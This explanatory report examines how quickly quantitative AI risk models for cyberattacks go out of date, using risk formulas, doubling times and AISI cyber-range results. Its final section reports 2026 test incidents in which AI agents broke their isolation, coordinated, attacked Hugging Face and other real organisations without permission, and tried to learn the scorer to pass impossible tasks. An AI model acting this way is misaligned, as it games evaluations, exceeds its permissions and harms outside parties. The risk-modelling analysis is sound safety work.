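# How long AI risk models stay valid when capabilities change quickly

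## What an AI risk model contains and when it is out of date

An AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, with estimates of how likely and how large that harm would be. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used similar models for decades. Researchers now build them for general-purpose AI systems, mainly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to build them too.

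*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm, the damage itself. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. For AI, the hazard is usually something a system can do, such as write working malicious software. Before that ability can cost a bank money, somebody has to want to attack the bank, get past its defences and find something worth stealing. Most of a risk model describes steps like these.

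### The formula for yearly harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reduces a misuse risk to four factors. One example of such a risk is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to release them.

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

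Each factor is a parameter, a number that somebody has to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that a success costs the victim $400,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $40 million of harm a year. If none of the groups uses AI, the $40 million is the baseline, the level of risk without the AI system under study.

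Now suppose that AI tools increase the number of groups by a fifth, the attempts per group from 10 to 15, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $500,000. Expected harm becomes $144 million, which is 3.6 times the baseline even though no single factor grew by more than 60%, because the four increases multiply. What AI adds to an actor's success, speed or scale is called uplift.

The chance of success combines the most detail, because an attack is a chain of steps that must all work. To calculate it, multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked. In one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues' most likely estimates are 50% for running malicious code on a small firm's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting confidential files. Those three steps alone reduce the attacker's chance of success to about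 32%. If an attacker has several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, where P₁, P₂ and so on are the chances of success for each route.

### Six steps from a scenario to a distribution of harm

Most of the effort in using the formula goes into choosing what to apply it to and finding defensible numbers. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, propose six steps for doing this.

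They begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a vector, or type of attack. For cyberattacks, they combine a five-level scale of actors, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with standard lists of targets and vectors, which gives 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence sites), favour attacks that have been common in the past, and keep some in which AI would plausibly make attackers more skilled, increase the number of attacks or enable a new kind of attack. They concede that this selection leans towards the past, but defend it because their models cover only the next twelve months.

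The modellers then structure each scenario, keeping the number of actors separate from the number of attempts per actor. AI can affect the two differently, by drawing new people into crime and by speeding up those already in it. To estimate the chance of success, the modellers work backwards from the harmful event to the events it requires, a technique engineers call fault tree analysis. They stop breaking these events down once an expert can estimate the probability of each part. A finer breakdown shows where the bottlenecks are and is easier to match to test results, but it forces experts to commit to particular pathways. If two experts picture different mechanisms, their combined estimates may not describe any single coherent attack.

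The third step fills in the baseline from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and a domain expert reviews the result. To test the review, the team replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false values and false reasons, then sent the set to one of its cybersecurity reviewers. His comments on all three pointed back towards the original figures. This is at best mild support for the review step, because only one reviewer was tested, he knew that the set might contain false values, and his only comment on administrator rights was that the estimates felt a little high. The team also warns in its notes that the source material behind all three original estimates is weak.

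There is hardly any direct data on the uplift from AI, so the fourth step is to pick key risk indicators, which are measurements that serve as indirect evidence for a parameter. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can use to score an AI system cheaply. They require that the research community accepts the benchmark, that its tasks resemble the step being modelled, and that the best systems still score well below the maximum. They then rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that span the range. Discussions of AI progress often use a different measure of capability, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

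In the fifth step, experts connect the indicator to the parameter through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. The team asks them to imagine a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that can reliably solve a given task, meaning more than nine times in ten, but nothing harder. The experts then estimate a criminal group's chance of success at the step being modelled if the group had that LLM. For each value, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and the team combines the revised estimates.

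The method produces a map from capability to parameter values. When a new AI system appears, the modellers can look up its benchmark score and read off the parameters without consulting the experts again. This is the feature of the method that most directly affects how long a model lasts. However, building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the risk domain. To save labour, the team also tried using LLMs as experts, giving each a written professional profile. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on nine cyber scenarios, compared the LLMs' estimates with those of nine human experts for the one scenario the humans had assessed. The simulated experts stayed close to the humans on probabilities but often gave much lower figures for quantities, such as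 the number of attackers.

The last step combines everything by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each parameter from an expert's range, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times with experts picked at random. For quantities without a natural ceiling, the team uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If damage ranges from $100,000 to $1.5 million and the most likely value is $300,000, the mean is about $467,000, so a long upper tail pulls the expected harm well above the most likely value. The output is a distribution of yearly harm, which gives the probability that damage exceeds any chosen amount.

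Two simplifications in that calculation probably lower the estimate. The simulation accounts for uncertainty about average values but not the full spread of outcomes, so it is likely to understate risks where rare events cause most of the harm. It also ignores that a higher success rate tends to attract more attackers. In the companion report, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them in seven of nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the report's exact numbers for decisions yet.

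### A network that estimates the chance of crossing a threshold

A second method starts from the decision about whether a risk is tolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that an AI system has raised cyber risk to a level society should not tolerate. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a few possible states. A node without incoming arrows has a starting probability for each state, and every other node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes whose arrows point to it.

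A three-node network can show how the calculation works. Suppose AI writing skill influences the credibility of a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up access), and credibility influences whether an employee clicks. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on automated, personalised emails, against 12% for traditional ones. This example uses those figures as the click rates for credible and non-credible emails. The other inputs are invented for illustration. Writing skill is equally likely to be high or low, and the email is credible 80% of the time if skill is high and 30% if it is low. The chance of a click is then 35%, rising to 46% if a new evaluation shows that skill is high. Working backwards, an analyst who observes only a click should raise the probability of high skill from 50% to 65%.

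The six-step method of Murray and colleagues also uses a Bayesian network for its final calculation. That network follows one attack from start to finish and produces a figure in dollars. The Berkeley network would cover many interacting conditions, including the quality of email filters and how fast defenders adapt, and would give the probability that a threshold node is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable". New evidence at any node would update the rest of the network, whereas in the six-step method new evidence enters mainly as a benchmark score. The Berkeley proposal is also less developed. It offers an illustrative phishing network and a list of evidence that could inform it, but no complete set of estimates.

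Updating a network works only if somebody keeps supplying evidence, and the paper stresses that the network's structure needs regular review as well as its parameters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a standard network also cannot contain a loop. This makes it hard to represent attackers and filters that adapt to each other.

### Evaluations, threat models, risk estimates and safety cases

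It helps to distinguish between four products that people often group together as AI risk assessments in public debate, because they go out of date differently.

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it solves. Several AI companies tie safeguards to these results and require stronger protections once a system passes a certain level of capability. The results describe only the system, not attackers or victims. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs.

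The threat model is the qualitative part of a risk model. It describes who or what causes the harm, by what route and against what target. For example, "A moderately skilled crew breaks into small firms with phishing emails and encrypts their files" is a threat model. Touzet and colleagues use the term only for cases with a deliberate adversary, but an account of how an AI system might escape human control has the same qualitative elements. A risk estimate adds the likelihood and size of the harm over a stated period, such as the $144 million a year above.

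A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. It starts with a claim and then supports it, while a risk model follows events in the order they would happen. Touzet and colleagues insist that a safety case cannot replace risk modelling, because it is not meant to cover all the important routes to harm or estimate their likelihood. If a safety case cites a risk estimate as evidence, it stays valid no longer than that estimate does. A benchmark score remains true of the system that was tested, but may be useless for judging its successor.

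### Shelf life depends on the decision

A risk model's shelf life is the time until its error grows large enough to change the decision it supports. This is a more useful way to judge whether a model is out of date than asking whether it is wrong, since no risk model of this kind is accurate to begin with.

Suppose a regulator allows the release of an AI system without further safeguards as long as expected ransomware damage stays under $500 million a year. If the estimate is $144 million, the regulator allows the release, and that decision is still right if the true figure is three times as high, at $432 million. If the estimate had been $450 million, a true figure 15% higher would have been enough to reverse the decision. Whether the decision stays right depends on the ratio between the threshold and the estimate, and on how fast the true figure rises toward the threshold.

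In the simplest case the estimate is right on the day of publication and the true harm then grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every d months (d is the doubling time), the model lasts

shelf life = d × log₂(threshold ÷ estimate).

With an illustrative doubling time of twelve months, the $144 million estimate stays valid for almost 22 months and the $450 million estimate for less than two months, even if both were produced with the same method and equal care. Real growth is unlikely to be this smooth. Harm can also fall as defences improve, in which case an old model leads to restrictions that are no longer needed.

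Many decisions do not involve a threshold. A security team deciding which of three defences to pay for first only needs to rank them, and if every estimate is too low by a factor of three, the ranking does not change. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that the same risk model may be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another. A model therefore has no single expiry date, and may be too outdated for setting a limit on release but still good enough for setting priorities.

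A risk model can also go out of date because uncertainty about the harm has grown. If the decision rule requires 95% confidence that harm stays under $500 million, a wider distribution can reverse the decision even when the central estimate doesn't change, because the decision depends on the upper end of the distribution.

A risk model's shelf life is hard to observe because nobody can observe the true expected harm. For catastrophic events, there may be no cases to count. Cybersecurity has plenty of cases, but Murray and colleagues point out that AI capability and attack statistics change at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. The owner of a risk model therefore has to look for signs that it has probably expired.

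### Three ways to expire

The most familiar problem is parameter change, where a number in the model becomes wrong because the world has changed, but the causal account still holds. If ransomware groups go from 10 attempts a year to 15, the modeler only has to replace the 10 in the formula. This problem shows up as a mismatch between a predicted and an observed quantity. Fixing it can be quick, particularly if a map from benchmark scores to parameter values already exists.

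Structural change adds, removes or reorders causes, so updating the numbers alone cannot repair the model. The ransomware formula multiplies the number of groups by attempts per group because people do the work and their time is limited. If AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, came to run whole campaigns without a crew, access to those agents would limit the number of attacks, and the number of criminals would matter much less. A modeller could still get the right total by inflating the attempts per group, but would wrongly conclude from the model that arrests are the way to reduce harm, when controlling access had become more important. A typical sign of structural change is an incident that fits none of the model's pathways. Murray and colleagues mention possibilities that their own choice of scenarios may have missed, including AI agents as attackers and self-spreading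 AI worms as a vector. After a structural change, modellers have to revisit their choice of scenarios and redo much of the later work.

In the third kind of failure, the evidence stops being informative, though the structure remains intact and the numbers may too for a while. For example, once the best systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, two systems of very different ability get the same score, and the map assigns them the same parameter values. The estimate may still be correct, but only by luck, since it would look the same if it were wrong. This failure is the easiest to overlook because there is no mismatch to notice. Repairing it requires a new indicator and a new round of elicitation to connect that indicator to the parameters.

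The three can occur together, and one release of a more capable AI system could cause them all. Whoever pays for a risk model therefore has to choose how much to spend and when. One policy is to build cheap models and revise them often, using update triggers, which are events named in advance that require a review, such as a major release or a new type of attack. The other is to delay serious investment until AI systems stabilise, on the view that an expensive model built now will soon be worthless. Waiting has what economists call option value, because it keeps a decision open until more is known. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing systems, and someone has to decide about each release using whatever estimate is available.

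## How rising capability changes the numbers in a risk model

How long a risk estimate stays usable depends equally on how fast AI systems improve and how much the risk model's parameters change in response. Several groups now measure the speed of improvement, but estimates of how much the parameters change are mostly guesswork.

### A shelf life for a single parameter

A parameter such as the number of attacks a criminal group launches in a year might grow in proportion to capability raised to a power b. Capability can be measured by the time horizon or anything else that keeps doubling. If b is 1, the parameter doubles whenever capability does, but if b is ½, capability has to quadruple before the parameter doubles.

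Let capability double every d months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), so the parameter has grown by 2^(bt/d), and an estimate frozen at the start is too low by that factor. To find when the error reaches k, the largest error the decision can tolerate, set 2^(bt/d) equal to k and solve for t:

shelf life = d × log₂(k) ÷ b

The table applies this with b = 1 and three doubling times close to recent measurements.

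| Capability doubles every | Estimate wrong by a factor of 2 after | Estimate wrong by a factor of 10 after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 26.6 months |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 15.6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 13.3 months |

If a regulator's limit is $500 million and its estimate of expected harm is $144 million, expected harm can grow by a factor of about 3.5 before it reaches the limit. If harm grows in proportion to capability, that takes about 14 months when capability doubles every 8 months, and about 7 months when it doubles every 4.

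Every entry in the table is inversely proportional to b, so halving b doubles it. A tenfold error takes more than four years to build up with b = ½ and d = 8, but less than seven months with b = 2 and d = 4. Anyone who quotes a single shelf life for a risk model has therefore assumed a value of b, even if they don't state it.

Expected harm also responds more strongly to capability than the parameters that make it up. The formula for yearly harm multiplies four parameters, and multiplying powers of capability adds their exponents. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success each have b = ½, expected harm has b = 2. If capability doubles every 4 months, each parameter would double every 8 months and expected harm every 2 months.

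### Why b is uncertain, and where growth has to stop

To estimate b, a modeller needs the parameter's value at two levels of capability, which can come from expert elicitation. Suppose the experts expect 10 attempts a year from a group whose AI system can solve a one-hour task, and 15 from a group whose system can solve a four-hour task. Then b = log₂(1.5) ÷ log₂(4), or about 0.29. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the number of attempts would double every 16 months.

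The weakness is that these pairs are opinions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their report on nine cyber scenarios that no verifiable data links a benchmark score to a change in a risk parameter. Their nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Modellers most need forecasts for the capability levels that the hard tasks represent. The estimates also rose more steeply along BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, than along Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The team could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant or because its five chosen tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. Either way, a value of b from one benchmark may not apply to another.

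Even the sign is in some doubt. In the two scenarios where AI did not increase expected harm, it appeared to reduce it. The LLM-simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. That could be true of weak tools, but Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline, which artificially lowered the averages. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI reduces risk in those scenarios, but it does suggest that b may be close to zero for a while and then rise.

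Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a 5% chance of success can grow at most twentyfold. The 70% chance of gaining administrator rights in the ransomware scenario can grow by a factor of only about 1.4, so that estimate can never be too low by a factor of two. One way to keep a projected probability below 1 is to apply the growth to the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). A 50% chance has odds of 1. If b is 1 and capability doubles three times, the odds rise to 2, 4 and 8, and the probability rises to 67%, 80% and 89%. The simple formula works well for rare successes, where odds and probabilities are almost equal, but it fails for steps that already succeed about half the time.

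The number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage are quantities with no ceiling of this kind, so they are likely to cause most of the error over a long period. They do face practical limits. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per actor was not the largest driver of change in any scenario, and the simulated experts' reasons included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure.

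### Chains of steps magnify small changes

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five work is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If better AI tools raise each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The attack is now 5.4 times as likely to succeed, although each step is only 1.4 times as likely. A reviewer who looks at the steps one by one might reasonably decide that none of the changes justifies a revision, and would leave the model's estimate of the overall risk far too low.

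Improving each step increases the overall chance of success by a smaller factor as the steps approach certainty. Raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 90% multiplies the overall chance by 3.5, while raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.7.

In real attack chains, some steps are much more likely to succeed than others, which makes it harder to predict when the overall success rate will change. If four steps succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the attack works 6.6% of the time. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise this only to 10%, whereas raising the weak one to 50% would raise it to 33%. Murray and colleagues found that their LLM-simulated experts often pointed to narrow bottlenecks like this, such as sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in attacks on large infrastructure. The simulated experts' explanations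 are only a hypothesis about infrastructure, but the arithmetic does not depend on them. One step can improve for a year with little effect on the attack's success rate, and then improvement in another can change it within weeks.

Correlation between steps weakens the magnification. If half of all target networks are badly run, so that each step succeeds 80% of the time, and half are well run, so that each succeeds 20% of the time, the average for every step is still 50%. But the chance that all five steps work is 16.4%, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably in a badly run network. If AI then raises the two rates to 90% and 50%, the average rises to 70% and overall success rises to 31%. That is 1.9 times the earlier figure, compared with 5.4 times for independent steps. If the steps all succeed or fail together, the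 attack's success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the same as each step's, so there is no magnification.

Multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the right answer when steps are correlated. In the example, the second step succeeds 68% of the time once the first has worked. Measuring each step separately and then multiplying the averages understates the probability of the attack and overstates how fast that probability grows. Murray and colleagues argue that using the same benchmark score for several steps captures part of the correlation, since one capable system improves them all. The score doesn't measure how well the victim runs its network, so the experts have to estimate that part of the correlation.

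Retries can matter more than either effect. An AI agent that fails at a step can often try again easily. If it gets three independent attempts at each step, a 50% chance per attempt becomes 87.5% per step, and a chain of five steps succeeds 51% of the time instead of 3.1%, even though the agent is no more skilled. Against a real organisation, some of the failed attempts would set off an alarm, so the benefit of retrying depends heavily on how alert the defenders are.

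The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, has documented a real chain of this length. A misconfiguration let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, but only by combining five separate techniques. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. An AI system found it for less than £150 in computing charges.

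### Doubling times for cyber and software tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the most useful source for d in a cyber risk model. AISI measures each task in a set of hacking exercises by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then finds each AI system's 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve through the best systems of each period. The 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

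In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, a figure the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single AI system kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off break, partly because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

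A modeller who assumed in November 2025 that capability doubles every 8 months would have expected it to grow by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, over the following twelve months. If it doubles every 4.7 months instead, it grows by a factor of 5.9, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.1. If it doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 8, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.8. For a parameter proportional to capability raised to the power b, the error is the capability forecast's error raised to the same power. The two errors are 1.4 and 1.7 for b = ½, and 4.3 and 8 for b = 2.

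Even so, using the outdated growth rate would have been much better than assuming no growth. If the true doubling time is 4.7 months and b is 1, a fixed estimate is wrong by a factor of 5.9 after a year, compared with 2.1 for one that grows at the outdated rate. The fixed estimate is wrong by a factor of two after 4.7 months, while the growing one takes more than 11 months to become that inaccurate. A model that includes a rough growth rate can therefore stay valid more than twice as long as one that records only current values, with almost no extra work.

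Other measurements support a doubling time of about four to six months in recent years. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks, a broader skill than hacking. Using METR's results for 80% reliability since late 2024, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because the two organisations test many of the same AI systems. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) cites his June 2025 estimate of about 5 months, which he made by applying METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. He made it five months before AISI estimated 8 months, and it is close to AISI's later figure. He also lists limitations, such as giving each system only one attempt.

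The period over which growth is measured can change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research that compared AI systems with ten professional security experts. The study estimates that offensive cyber capabilities double every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, and every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. Over a year, capabilities would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the slower rate and 4.3 at the faster one. For a risk model covering the next twelve months, the more recent period is the better guide, although it includes fewer AI systems.

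AISI's horizons probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of the same systems. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so that results remain comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates become too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI has also found that recent systems benefit more from larger budgets. The limit may therefore lower their horizons more than those of older systems, in which case the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

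### Jumps on two simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack, and the results show how uneven progress can be. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring a weakly defended network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished the chain.

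The average number of steps rose by less than 40%, while the share of completed attacks rose from zero to 30%. A risk model based on the average would have shown only a modest improvement, even though complete takeovers had occurred for the first time. The share of complete takeovers is usually the better indicator for estimating harm, since an attacker who stops at step 16 may have gained very little.

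AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the completion rate. Each version made only ten attempts, so some of the difference could be luck. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new system in between, so a modeller who tracked only product launches would have missed the change.

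AISI then spent five months building a much harder task with the security firm SpecterOps. The task was set in "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with stronger security, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The goal was to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research part of the network. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use in its place. The builders did not plant a route to this goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the AI systems received only the objective.

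AISI published the results in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no system released in 2026 would solve the network. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

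A smooth growth formula cannot describe a jump from an observed success rate of zero. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after AISI's April test. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and b = 1, five months of progress should make a parameter about 2.1 times as large. But GPT-5.6 Sol's observed success rate was zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. A modeller can instead treat the zero as uncertain. Ten failures in ten attempts, for instance, are compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of up to 26%. The model then allows for a jump but does not predict when it will happen.

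The formula also assumes that capability rises a little every day, but users get new capabilities all at once when a developer releases a new system. A risk model can therefore be adequate one day and badly wrong the next. Because the doubling time is an average over many releases, it describes growth over a long period reasonably well but is a poor guide to the change from any single release.

Bottlenecks make the steps more abrupt. If a network requires a skill that earlier systems lack, the result stays at zero until a system acquires that skill, however much its other skills improve. AISI's observations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. To solve Zero Energy, both Astra systems formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

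For a parameter with a known bottleneck, it may be better to estimate the chance that each new release removes the bottleneck than to give a single expected shelf life, which would hide most of the risk that the parameter becomes obsolete early. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 20% per release and that a relevant release arrives every two months. The parameter then lasts ten months on average, but there is a 20% chance that the next release makes it obsolete and about a 49% chance that one of the next three does.

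One dramatic result should not set the growth rate for a whole risk model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of tests. On tasks involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither system solved an "elite" task. On scenarios that require a full attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Depending on the test, then, success grew by a factor of 4.5, by a factor of about two, or not at all. Even if a benchmark's tasks are similar in kind to a step of the attack, it can mislead if they are easier or harder than that step.

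### What a capability score leaves out

The conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what a modeller can conclude from it. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these systems refuse to help with attacks. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond. A misconfigured router let the AI systems reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security also reports that one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and the network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

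These caveats affect different parameters. Because of the router fault, the test provides little evidence about the chance of getting into a network from outside. It provides none about the chance of avoiding detection by people, because no security staff were present. The disabled safeguards matter for the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted use of the system. Murray and colleagues discuss this factor but leave it out of their calculations because determined users could still get around most safeguards at the time. Zero Energy does measure the chance of taking over the network once inside, unobserved and with an unrestricted system. The observed rate is 100%, but 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

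That result looks less alarming as one step in a chain of events that must all happen for an attack to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 30% chance of obtaining unrestricted use of the system, a 20% chance of getting into the network and a 50% chance of avoiding the security staff. Even if the takeover itself is certain, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Against a company whose staff catch nine out of ten intruders, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. The risk differs by a factor of five even though the capability score is the same.

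The result may also be an underestimate, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on it. AISI describes its findings as a minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest systems could compromise some UK company networks on their own, and he advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His reading of the evidence seems fair. It suggests that the takeover step needs a new number now, and that the other steps need checking before anyone revises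 the total.

Risk can keep rising after a success rate reaches its ceiling, because attempts can get cheaper. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, but the median cost per successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A budget of $10,000 therefore pays for about 23 runs with the first and 59 with the second. A modeller who tracks only success rates would miss this improvement, which belongs under attempts per actor in the formula for yearly harm.

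When a closed system improves, the number of actors with the same capability rises only after a delay. Open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, trail the leading closed systems in cyber capability by four to seven months, according to an AISI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. If it holds, modellers will have a few months' notice before a closed system's new capability reaches people whom no company can cut off. AISI cautions that its comparison does not show whether open-weight systems will match the more recent jumps on the same schedule. A sensible model would therefore update the success rate when a closed system improves, and date the rise in the number of actors several months later, with a wide range around that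 date.

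## How agents, new architectures and new training methods break a model's assumptions

Updating a risk model's numbers can fix it only if the model still contains the right causes. The nine cyber models of Murray and colleagues all begin with people, from hobbyists to state agencies, who decide to attack somebody and use AI to do it better. Jackson and colleagues point out that the frameworks security teams use to describe cyberattacks were also designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without any person having decided to attack them.

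### Attacks by agents under test

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a known flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that those with impossible tasks could still pass. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was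 outside their task but joined in anyway.

Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

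A few days later AISI reported an incident of its own. It had run a single hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI's researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, so the count overstates how varied the actions were. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

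These incidents provide little evidence of how often a released system with its safeguards on would do the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, both in its own three incidents and at AISI. In Anthropic's incidents, the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that they did not break out of their test environment. The incidents are direct evidence about testing, however, because developers and institutes routinely test systems without these safeguards.

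### Testing as a source of harm

No criminal took part in these incidents, so a modeller would enter zero criminals into the formula for yearly harm and get zero. Updating the success rate or the damage per attack would not have changed that result, because the model did not include the route by which the harm arose. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. For a type of attack that does not yet occur, the baseline number of actors and attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. They say that an entirely new AI threat would need a different modelling approach from theirs.

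One possible repair is a second branch that begins with the developer's or tester's own activity:

Expected yearly harm from testing = number of runs × chance that a run can reach outside systems × chance that the agent then acts harmfully × damage per incident

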